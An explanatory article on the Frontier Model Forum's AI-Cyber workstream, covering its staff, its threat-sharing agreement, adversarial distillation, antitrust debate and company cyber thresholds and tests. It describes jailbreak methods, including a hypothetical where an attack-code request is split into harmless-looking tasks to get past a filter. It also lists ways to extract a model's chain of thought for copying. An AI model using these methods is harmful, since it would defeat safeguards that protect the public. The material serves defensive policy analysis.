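# The Frontier Model Forum's AI-Cyber Workstream: Leadership and Output

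## The Forum and the start of its cyber work, 2023–2024

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit through which six companies that build highly capable AI models cooperate on safety and security. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on July 26, 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on May 20, 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. Its AI-Cyber workstream studies how attackers could use advanced AI models to break into computer systems, and what developers should do about it. A separate programme, described on the Forum's *AI Security Workstream* page, covers the security of the models themselves and of the systems on which companies train and run them.

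The Forum concentrates on large risks to public safety from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and from advanced cyberattacks. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. Its working definition of a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months, so the threshold rises as better models are deployed. Performance can be measured on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk abilities.

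The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations and business leagues, and its members' fees fund it. Organisations in this category may lobby, but the Forum states that it does not. Whether that is true depends on what counts as lobbying. When the Forum began, Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Fortune (2023) that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count. By that definition the Forum does lobby, because it sent five written responses to US government bodies between September 2024 and March 2026, and its executive director testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026. American disclosure law is narrower and exempts both congressional testimony and comments that an agency has publicly invited. Fagan said that preventing undue influence was the responsibility of policymakers, not the Forum.

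An operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees the executive director, but the Forum's account of its governance does not name the representatives. At the founding, the companies also promised an advisory board within months, Fortune reported. A 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page still promised a global advisory board with leaders from across the AI field, but the current page does not. The member companies, which pay the Forum's fees, are the only overseers it describes.

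### The workstream and its vocabulary

The Frontier Model Forum publicly announced its cyber work on August 29, 2024, in a progress update that listed five workstreams. Three covered particular threats ("Frontier AI and Bio", "Frontier AI and Cyber" and "Frontier AI Security"), and two covered safety evaluations and safety frameworks in general. For cyber, the Forum had begun to convene an internal standing group of the people who lead threat modelling (working out who might attack, how, and with what effect) and evaluation (testing what a model can do). The biology workstream was a little further along, as it already had its standing group and had started workshops with outside specialists.

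According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, the workstream aims to develop shared understandings of threats, tests and safeguards, and common approaches to deciding how much cyber ability is too much. It relies on security staff at the member companies and on outside experts in fields such as cryptography and incident response. Experts review all material before the Forum releases it, because a paper on how AI could help attackers might also help them. The Forum does not identify the reviewers or describe what they have held back, so an outsider cannot tell whether a short list of publications reflects little work or a lot of unpublished work.

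Most of the difficulty in this field comes from dual-use abilities, which are useful for both attack and defence. Finding software flaws is the clearest example. In November 2024 a Google team described how its AI agent had found a zero-day in SQLite, a widely used database engine. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. A defender who finds one can report it for the maintainers to fix, but a criminal with the same agent could use it to break into systems that run the software.

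Attackers already had plenty of help from other tools and sources before AI, so the risk from a model depends on its uplift, the help it gives beyond those. A model gives a lot of uplift if it writes a working attack for an amateur, and almost none if it repeats a textbook. Testers measure ability in realistic conditions with a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model tries to attack or defend. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes "The Last Ones", a range that imitates a small company network with weak defences.

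Companies tie such measurements to decisions through a frontier AI framework, a published policy for finding and managing severe risks from their most capable models. The company names the risks, sets capability thresholds, and tests its models against them. Thresholds are levels of ability that trigger further assessment or stronger safeguards. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, every Forum member committed to publishing a framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. All members' frameworks now treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

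However, a company's safeguards protect only its own model. In adversarial distillation, a rival breaks the company's terms by training another model on that model's outputs at scale, and the new model acquires abilities from the original without its safeguards.

### What the cyber work adds to the three mandates

The workstream contributes most directly to best practice. Its job is to get competing companies to agree on threats, tests and thresholds, and then to publish as much of the agreement as is safe. The main result is the February 2026 report on cyber risk. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, also chairs the expert group drafting a US standard for frontier AI frameworks within INCITS AI, part of an American standards body for information technology, according to *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, a set of biographies from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.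 If members can agree on cyber thresholds, the group could use them in drafting the standard.

The cyber work gives companies an urgent subject for information-sharing. The voluntary agreement of March 2025 covers advanced cyber threats, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

The Forum carries out its research mandate mainly through grants. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the fund began in October 2023 and totals more than $10 million. The money came from the four founding companies and philanthropic partners, including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, so the companies were less directly involved in choosing grantees. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund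 directly since then.

Some of this money did go to cyber research. A call for proposals that closed in January 2025 included cybersecurity among its subjects, according to an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The results came on December 11, 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. Two of the projects are plainly about cyber:

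- Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. That is close to a direct measurement of uplift.
- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer.

A third grant, to Nemesys Insights for an "ICS Benchmark and Human Uplift Study", is probably also about cyber. The Forum did not spell out ICS, but in security work it usually stands for industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations, waterworks and factories. The Forum also did not give the size of individual grants, so the share of the $5 million that went to cyber is unknown.

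Two or three grants out of 11 is a fair share for one subject among several, but they came late, more than two years after the fund began. When Meserole summed up the fund's record that same December in *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, the only evaluation he named was a biology one, the Virology Capability Test.

### Who leads the work

The founding companies announced Meserole's appointment on October 25, 2023. He came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he directed the AI and Emerging Technology Initiative. The Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole* gives his background as interpretable machine learning and computational social science. He had co-led an international group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism, and organised unofficial US-Chinese talks on AI and national security.

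Among the named people below him, Laura Courchesne, the Forum's managing director, is closest to the cyber work. According to her fellowship biography from the Center for a New American Security, *Dr. Laura Courchesne*, she works with AI companies on biological, nuclear, cyber and security risks and oversees information-sharing, including threat intelligence. She has done field research in Ukraine on Russian disinformation and cyber operations. The biography does not link her to the AI-Cyber workstream by name.

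The Frontier Model Forum planned for one person to manage both its AI-Cyber and AI Security workstreams, according to its job advertisement *Head of AI Security*. This head would set their direction with the Forum's leadership, run working groups and workshops, and write papers for members to read before meetings. The head would also talk to experts inside and outside the member companies to learn where safety practices agreed and where they differed, then work towards consensus on threats, tests, thresholds and safeguards. The head would manage each publication from first draft to release.

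The job is to convene people and edit their work. The Forum asked first for experience managing collaborative projects and for strong writing, and treated an advanced degree or long professional experience in AI or cybersecurity as an advantage. The duties do not include testing models. That fits an organisation whose members have the models and the testers, but it also means the workstream can publish only what those members agree on.

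The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Security Manager* describes an assistant post supporting both workstreams through literature reviews, memos, surveys of expert networks, help with workshops and some administration. The Forum's *Director of Programs* advertises a more senior post supervising its core workstreams, including cybersecurity. The advertisements are undated, so it is unclear whether the Forum intended all three posts to exist at the same time.

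No reliable source shows that the Forum filled the two AI Security posts or names anyone who has held them. Meserole is the only person from the Forum in the NIST biographies from May 2026.

The companies' own participants are almost as hard to identify. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* included statements supporting a new method for rating ways around a model's safeguards. The statements came from Hart Rossman of Amazon Web Services, Sarah Heck of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Sasha Baker of OpenAI, but none came from Meta. Ferreira (2026) had covered the method by November 10 in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

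These people endorsed the work, but that does not mean they did it. Rossman is a vice-president of security; the others hold posts in public affairs, policy or responsible AI. Heck thanked the security experts at member companies "who put this together" but did not name them. The Forum normally publishes under its own name and does not identify the experts it draws on. This may make it easier for employees of rival firms to speak freely, but it also keeps readers from judging who shaped a given conclusion.

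### The first cyber publication

On November 22, 2024, less than three months after announcing the workstream, the Forum published an issue brief, *AI for Cyber Defense*, which sorts the defensive uses of advanced AI into five groups.

- Process automation covers routine work in a security team. AI can rank alerts by severity, connect alerts that a person might not link, pass them to the right responder and suggest which employees have more access than they need.
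- Querying and analysis lets staff ask about an incident in ordinary language. Models can also summarise logs, cross-reference forensic evidence, translate material about foreign attackers and help explain what a piece of malware does.
- Vulnerability discovery and patching includes fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program random or malformed input until something breaks. AI can write the test code, confirm that a crash is a real flaw and propose a repair.
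- Open-source intelligence means watching forums, social media and the dark web for new threats, and turning the findings into reports.
- Exercises and training range from invented crisis scenarios to mock phishing emails that fit a particular organisation.

Much of this list would be just as useful to an attacker, most obviously convincing phishing emails and automated flaw-finding. The Forum acknowledged that general-purpose AI is dual-use and concluded that defenders should develop and deploy its defensive abilities before malicious applications arise. But the brief also cites reports that malicious use had already begun, with a North Korean group using language models for vulnerability research and targeted phishing, and a Russian intelligence unit using them for reconnaissance and scripting.

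The evidence for the defensive benefits is uneven. The SQLite discovery is a concrete result, and the Forum also cited a working paper in which Microsoft researchers found that security staff with access to AI tools resolved incidents faster. Most of the other entries describe what AI can or may do, without measurements.

The Forum covered the limits more briefly. Models raise false alarms and miss real threats, attackers can manipulate them, and users often cannot see why a model reached its answer. Good training data is hard to gather without compromising privacy. The best models need a lot of computing power, and smaller substitutes may be less accurate. Bias in the training data can lead a model to overlook new kinds of threat, and changing regulation may affect which models a defender can use. These cautions are sensible, but nearly all would also apply to AI in a bank or a hospital,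 and the Forum gave no error rates to help a security team decide what to delegate to AI.

The Forum was firmer on human oversight. It wanted people to keep making the important decisions in automated processes, with alerts going to a security team and staff checking changes to access rights before they took effect. It advised designers to build systems that assist operators and ask for human input at critical points. It accepted that full automation might sometimes be possible if people could still oversee the decisions, but it ruled out AI for tasks that demand perfect accuracy. This advice suited the tools of 2024, when the Forum could describe agents that plan and learn by trial and error as a research topic. By December 2026, the AI Security Institute was reporting models that broke into a well-defended test network without human help. A defender who waits for approval at each step may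 be too slow against such an attacker.

The brief may not belong to the AI-Cyber workstream. The Forum issued it in a series on AI security that began in July 2024 with *Foundational Security Practices*, a paper about protecting AI systems. An earlier copy of the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page listed no publications, and the later one lists only the February 2026 report. If one person ran both workstreams, the label may have mattered little inside the Forum.

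The brief also did not address the workstream's stated aims, since it contains no threat model, no test of dangerous ability and no threshold. The biology programme moved faster on those subjects. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the Forum published four biology briefs, on types of evaluation, levels of reporting, thresholds and safeguards. It also published general reports on frontier AI frameworks during 2025, but its next publication devoted to cyber risk came on February 13, 2026, almost fifteen months after "AI for Cyber Defense". The review for dangerous detail may explain part of the delay, as may the agreement on sharing threat information, which gave the companies a private channel for material they would not want to publish.

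## The agreement to share threat information, 2025–2026

The private channel officially opened on March 28, 2025, when the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about frontier AI risks. The agreement covers biological, chemical and nuclear risks as well as cyber ones. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what members could exchange and what legal protection they needed.

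The Forum had also tried out some briefings. When Anthropic was publishing several jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and when OpenAI was publishing reports on malicious use of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. These were easy cases because the companies had chosen to publish the material anyway. Sharing evidence that an unreleased model is unexpectedly good at hacking would be harder, since a rival could learn something commercially useful from it.

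### What members can share

Anything a member shares must fall into one of three categories. The Forum defined them at the start and repeated them in its issue brief of May 12, 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The cyber examples here are illustrations.

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. A cyber example is a prompt that gets a model to write ransomware despite its safeguards.
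- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Members can share details of likely attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave. A cyber example is a list of internet addresses that a hacking group is using to try to steal a model.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. A cyber example is a test result showing that a model can break into a company network without human help.

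The second category covers only attacks on AI models, whereas the AI-Cyber workstream mainly studies attacks that use them. If a gang hacked a hospital with a model's help and without needing a jailbreak, the attack would not clearly count as a threat or a vulnerability under the published definitions. It would count as a capability of concern only if the model's ability were dangerous enough. Members may interpret the categories more broadly, as the trial briefings on OpenAI's reports suggest.

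### How the agreement works

Sharing is voluntary and, for now, limited to members. The Forum has set up legal and technical arrangements for confidential exchange, which it says protect intellectual property and ensure that the companies comply with antitrust law. The Forum does not include the agreement in its list of publications, so outsiders cannot see how quickly a company should pass on a finding, who checks what recipients do with it, or what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

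The rules on use are more public. In its May 2026 brief the Frontier Model Forum set out nine purposes for which a recipient may use shared information:

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Close known safety gaps, for example by generating synthetic data for further training |
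| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including exercises in which testers attack the model |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Study responsible development and support independent evaluation |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
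| Monitoring and detection | Spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix security gaps in its own systems |

These uses overlap, and together they cover nearly everything a safety team would want to do. They exclude commercial use, but that limit is hard to enforce. The same examples of attack code could be used to train a model to refuse such requests or to write better attack code. A company that has seen a rival's test results can't avoid knowing how strong the rival's next model is when it makes commercial decisions.

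In a hypothetical use of the agreement, testers at Company A split a request for attack code into a dozen harmless-looking programming tasks, and the model writes every part of a working attack. Company A fixes its filter. Its lawyers check the write-up for customer data and trade secrets, and the company then shares the technique and some sample prompts as a vulnerability. Security staff at Company B try the prompts on their own model, which is a permitted vulnerability assessment, and half of them work. They generate thousands of variations and train the model to recognise the pattern, which counts as safe development. They also add the original prompts to the tests for their next model, which is a permitted evaluation.

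None of the nine uses would let Company B tell customers that Company A's model is unsafe, or train its own model on the attack code to improve its programming ability. Because sharing is voluntary, Company A could have fixed its filter without telling anyone, leaving Company B's model exposed.

### Results of the first year

In a progress update of February 16, 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts in cyber and biology. These are documents on emerging practice for what models should output, with datasets for testing them.

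This may be the most useful result for cyber. A request for code that scans a network for weak points could come from the network's owner or from an attacker. A model is little use to defenders if it refuses all such requests, but granting them all helps attackers. If the six companies' models refuse roughly the same requests, an attacker gains less by trying each model in turn. The Forum hoped to say more about these resources later in 2026, but its September 10 list of publications had no title on dual-use prompts. Some of the material may never appear there, because the Forum also planned to share tools that were too sensitive to publish.

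The Forum gave no counts, described no cases and cited no outside check. In May it called the first year's results "promising" and reported concrete improvements across member firms, again without an example. The need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, but it applies less to the number of items shared, the number of companies that contributed or the usual time to a fix.

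### Adversarial distillation

The clearest public account of the channel in use is Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, it reported on April 6, 2026, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. Two days later, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the effort "a strong first step". It described the effort as a plan that the companies had announced, but the Forum's list of publications contains no such announcement.

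In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, explained in Senate testimony that Google researchers developed the modern form in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Developers now often use it to create training data. Companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and an open model's licence may allow anyone to distil it. Someone copying a model without authorisation usually sees only the teacher's answers, while an authorised developer may also be able to use the teacher's internal workings.

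The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (February 23, 2026) describes the main methods of copying a model. Several target the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Companies usually hide the full chain because it is such good training material. A copier can ask the model to show its reasoning on hard problems, correct draft reasoning, or grade answers and explain its standards in detail. Copiers can also collect large numbers of ordinary prompts and answers. A more elaborate method is to train a second program to tell the copy's answers from the original's, then adjust the copy until the program no longer can.

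Misuse is hard to detect because each of these methods also has innocent uses. Someone who asks for hundreds of worked solutions may be building a rival model or a mathematics course. Sharing information can help because each company sees only its own traffic, and someone trying to copy a model looks less suspicious to each company if they spread their requests across three.

The Forum warned that someone planning cyberattacks might copy a model's advanced coding abilities but not its safety training. This is plausible, but the brief includes no measurement of how much hacking ability survives the copying and cites no attack that used a distilled model. The Forum lists the brief under its AI Security workstream, not its AI-Cyber workstream.

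*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that companies' own defences are necessary but insufficient. It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both identified the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a source of such attacks. Large-scale distillation still takes a lot of computing power, so IAPS sees export controls as one way for governments to limit it.

The companies also have a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying their products. That does not make the security concern false, but it gives members more to gain from cooperating on distillation than on any other subject. Their willingness to share information about distillation is therefore weak evidence that they would also share an embarrassing flaw in one of their own models.

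### The antitrust question

American antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, and sharing information can violate the law if it helps companies fix prices or shut out a rival. In a regulatory comment that cited Bloomberg's report, the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, said the companies were unsure what they could lawfully share about distillation and that clearer rules would lead to more cooperation.

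The Justice Department acknowledged that the 2024 withdrawal of guidelines on collaboration between competitors had left industry without federal guidance. Together with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it asked the public what new guidance should cover, including on information-sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, replied in May that the agencies should create safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. A safe harbour is a defined kind of conduct that the authorities agree to treat as lawful. State attorneys general, however, rejected bright-line safe harbours for information-sharing in general and preferred to look at each arrangement as a whole, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

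In September 2026 the debate turned to a much more contentious proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate a slower pace of AI development. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Ferguson was speaking for himself, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates that the administration came to share his view. Less than a week after he spoke, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covered a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at their subscribers' expense.

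When companies agree to delay new models, they reduce what customers can buy, but a company that warns a rival about a jailbreak and helps fix it takes nothing away from customers. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller similarly argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Sharing information about distillation probably carries more antitrust risk than sharing jailbreaks, because it could lead several leading companies to cut off the same would-be competitor. One remedy would be a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it views a proposed arrangement. Several of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggested such letters when asked about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed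 guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A letter would suit the Forum's agreement better than it would suit a slowdown, because the agreement already has a narrow scope and a written list of permitted uses.

### Voluntary sharing and its critics

Antitrust is only one of the legal worries that can discourage sharing. In its May 2026 brief the Frontier Model Forum was more concerned about confusion between three activities:

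- Information-sharing is a continuing exchange, usually before anything has gone wrong. A company that warns its peers about a new jailbreak is sharing.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, and it is usually compulsory. A company that tells a regulator about the theft of a model is reporting.
- Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it. The affected company normally leads it, sometimes with outside investigators or government agencies.

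The Forum limits itself to sharing information. Two days after the brief, it presented slides with the same title at a NIST workshop. The slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), state that the Forum is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

The Forum argued that the exchange should stay voluntary because it depends on trust. Companies hold back if they fear that a disclosure will bring a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss. The Forum warned especially against rules that would automatically require companies to report anything they share. Near misses, for example, may be valuable early warnings, but most fall below any sensible threshold for compulsory reporting, so regulators would lose them if companies stopped sharing. It also argued for a narrow scope, which brings together the teams that can fix a given problem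 and spares them many irrelevant messages.

The Forum accepts that compulsory reporting can exist alongside voluntary sharing. It asked for precise definitions, written with input from the companies that would have to report, and for deadlines that leave time to investigate. Its members would benefit from both. Companies already have to plan for compulsory reporting. In August 2025, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released a model framework that includes reports of serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on severity. METR based its November version mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and partly on California's SB 53, a transparency law. It offered the text as an aid to compliance, not as its own recommendation.

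People outside the companies who find jailbreaks have argued for wider access. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published in August 2026 by Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing non-profit FAR.AI, says that many developers offer outsiders no proper way to report a jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports, but usually under confidentiality terms that may stop a researcher from warning other companies with the same flaw. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, which is not a Forum member, about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

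They want companies to use the Forum's channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. In the longer run, they would add an independent clearing house that takes reports from anyone, grades their severity, and alerts every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. Companies would have a limited time to fix a flaw before the finder could publish it. The clearing house would also publish statistics on how common jailbreaks are and how long repairs take. Their precedent is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws in roughly this way since 1988.

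The Forum wants to protect companies from liability so that they will share information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that fear of liability may lead a company to ignore a report, because a record of known risks could later help someone suing it. A private exchange among members does not address this problem, since a company that ignores a report has nothing to share. The Forum's argument about trust is convincing for details of individual flaws, but it does not justify withholding totals, which would not expose any company or method.

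In February 2026, the Forum intended to try sharing threat information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May, it was still working on that and exploring exchanges with governments. As of September 10, its list of publications included no announcement that either had happened. Meanwhile, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three Forum members planned a new safety standards body of their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

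## The February 2026 report on managing cyber risk

The AI-Cyber workstream's main publication is *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, which the Frontier Model Forum released on February 13, 2026. The workstream issued it jointly with the Frontier AI Frameworks workstream, which studies how companies write and apply these frameworks. The report draws on discussions among experts from the member companies. It covers the steps in the order a company would take them, starting with imagining the attacks, then setting thresholds, testing models against them, and adding and testing safeguards.

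The report belongs to a series on putting frontier AI frameworks into practice. It followed four general reports from 2025: *Frontier Capability Assessments* in April, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* and *Frontier Mitigations* in June, and *Third-Party Assessments* in August. The cyber report was the first on a single area of risk, and it was still the only one on the Frontier Model Forum's list in September 2026. When the series began, the Forum argued that applying frameworks in similar ways would allow meaningful comparisons between companies' safety assurances, an aim the cyber report only partly meets.

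### Modelling an attack

In its June 2025 report on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum listed four criteria for a risk severe enough for these frameworks. The model must add danger beyond existing tools, and the harm must be very large (tens of billions of dollars, for instance), have a credible path to happening, and be sudden or hard to reverse. An attack that cuts power to several cities might qualify, but a scam that empties one bank account would not.

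Threat modelling starts from an outcome of that size and works backwards. The Frontier Model Forum suggested studying past disasters, such as the Morris worm of 1988 and the NotPetya malware of 2017, and consulting security specialists. The company then writes a detailed scenario that covers the attacker, the flaws they exploit, each step they take and the likely damage. Security staff call the sequence of steps a kill chain, and they can draw on catalogues of known attack tactics and techniques, such as MITRE ATT&CK, to write it.

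The next task is to find the bottlenecks, the steps that a given attacker can't manage alone. Suppose a small criminal group wants to shut down a power company. It can find out who works there and write convincing emails, but it can't discover a new flaw in the company's software or move through its network unnoticed. A model that improves the emails changes little, while one that finds the flaw could turn a failed attack into a blackout. A state intelligence agency already employs people who can find such flaws and move through networks unnoticed, so the same model might only save it time.

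The Forum advised developers to aim their safeguards at bottlenecks, state their assumptions, link each threat to a test, and update the whole threat model as attackers change their methods. This is sound advice, but the Forum's example of a test was SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well an AI model fixes reported problems in real software, a skill only indirectly related to attacks. The Forum also wrote that several firms had built cyber threat modelling into their risk management, but it didn't publish a worked example, so outsiders can't check which bottlenecks those firms chose.

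### Two thresholds and six wordings

A company can base a threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. It can also use an estimate of the likelihood and size of the harm, which addresses danger directly, but nobody can make such estimates reliably yet. Most Forum members compromise by using capability thresholds, while Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes. Capability thresholds are also common outside the Forum. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every policy in its original 2024 comparison used them.

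The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' cyber thresholds converge on two ideas:

- **Non-expert uplift:** a model significantly helps people with little cybersecurity expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks.
- **Autonomous cyberattack:** an AI system carries out an attack from start to finish without human intervention. Human operators need rest and can only do so much at once, but such a system could attack many targets continuously.

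The table below breaks down the wording the Frontier Model Forum collected from each company, as of January 2026. The Forum included only thresholds on which it saw consensus. The table omits Microsoft's two lower levels.

| Company and level | Attacker's skill | Target | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderate, such as an undergraduate's knowledge of the field | Not specified | Automates the exploitation of new, high-value flaws |
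| Anthropic | Not specified | Not specified | Enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta | Not specified | Well-protected company network; popular, secure software | Automates a whole break-in, or the discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium | Includes critical infrastructure | Not specified; the model helps a person |
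| Microsoft, Critical | Low, or expert with ample resources | Hardened, in the expert's case | Not specified; the model helps a person |
| OpenAI, High | Not specified | Reasonably hardened | Automates whole operations, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not specified | Hardened, including critical real-world systems | Develops zero-day exploits without human help, or plans and runs a new kind of attack from one broad goal |

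The companies agree less than the Forum's summary suggests. Only Amazon and Microsoft mention attackers of limited skill, and the undergraduate in Amazon's entry is not quite a non-expert. Meta and OpenAI are the clearest about attacks that run from start to finish without a person. No company's entry plainly contains both ideas, and Google's contains neither. Google's threshold is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at a severe scale. The companies agree more on the discovery of new vulnerabilities, which all of them except Google mention. Only Meta lists widespread economic damage from fraud and scams.

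It is also unclear whether Anthropic's entry was a working threshold. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed Anthropic's thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, AI research and autonomy, but none for cyber. Anthropic may have been watching for dangerous cyber abilities without tying them to fixed safeguards.

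These differences could lead companies to different decisions about the same model. For example, a model might be able to find serious new flaws and write working exploits when a recent graduate guides it, but not to run a whole attack. It would cross Amazon's threshold and probably Microsoft's High level. It would not produce the automated break-in that Meta describes, and its place on OpenAI's scale would depend on how much of the work it did by itself. Google would have to estimate the expected harm.

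Much also depends on undefined terms. Companies write of "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Forum acknowledged that each company must judge for itself how much help that is. "Hardened" and "best practice" are similarly vague when applied to targets. The Forum said the field might need to agree on definitions, but did not propose any.

It is also difficult to decide what to compare the model with. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* compares it with other publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) measures uplift against a world without generative AI. If a free model already gave attackers the same help as a new one, the new model could still cross Google's threshold but might not cross Amazon's. Google could still take the free model into account later, when deciding whether its own was safe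 to release.

Neither baseline is obviously right. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum noted that a fixed baseline is consistent but can hold back a careful company while less careful rivals carry on. A moving baseline adapts to events, but every company can use the last release to justify adding a little more risk, which the Forum called "risk creep". The Forum left the choice open, and the cyber report does not settle it.

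### Testing models

Developers often test a model at three points. They test it before adding safeguards to find its full ability, and again afterwards to see how far the safeguards reduce it. They also test as close to release as possible, because late training can make a model stronger. The Frontier Model Forum described five methods:

- In **capture-the-flag exercises**, a model solves security puzzles in an isolated environment, for example by breaking into a test machine. Testers supply hacking tools to see the most it can do, but each company does this differently, which makes results hard to compare. The model also has a clearer goal than a real attacker would, and may have seen published solutions in training.
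- **Cyber ranges** are more realistic because the model must plan many steps across a whole network. They have the same problem with tools, and may not include anyone defending the network.
- **Benchmarks** are standard sets of questions or tasks, which testers can repeat cheaply. Some cover knowledge, some practical ability, and some whether a model refuses harmful requests. Scores are misleading if the training data contained the answers, and a benchmark loses its value once models score near the top.
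- In **red-teaming**, security experts probe a model themselves and look for dangerous abilities that a standard test would miss.
- **Controlled trials**, or uplift studies, compare people who have AI help with people who have only ordinary resources, such as a search engine.

The cyber report gives no specific weaknesses for the last two methods, but in April 2025 the Forum wrote that red-teaming takes experts and time, and that uplift trials are extremely resource-intensive. Trials can also make an attack look easier than it is, because the organisers remove some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as deciding what to aim for.

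The Forum's list of nine benchmarks gives an idea of how little the companies' tests overlap:

| Benchmark | Companies citing it |
|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | OpenAI |
| CyberGym | Anthropic |
| CyberSecEval 4 | Meta |
| CTIBench | Amazon |
| Cybench | Amazon, Anthropic, Meta |
| CyberMetric | Amazon |
| SecBench | Microsoft |
| SECURE | Amazon |
| SWE-bench Verified | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |

Only two of the nine have more than one company behind them, and one of those is the general software test. The Forum said the list was incomplete, so there may be more overlap than it shows.

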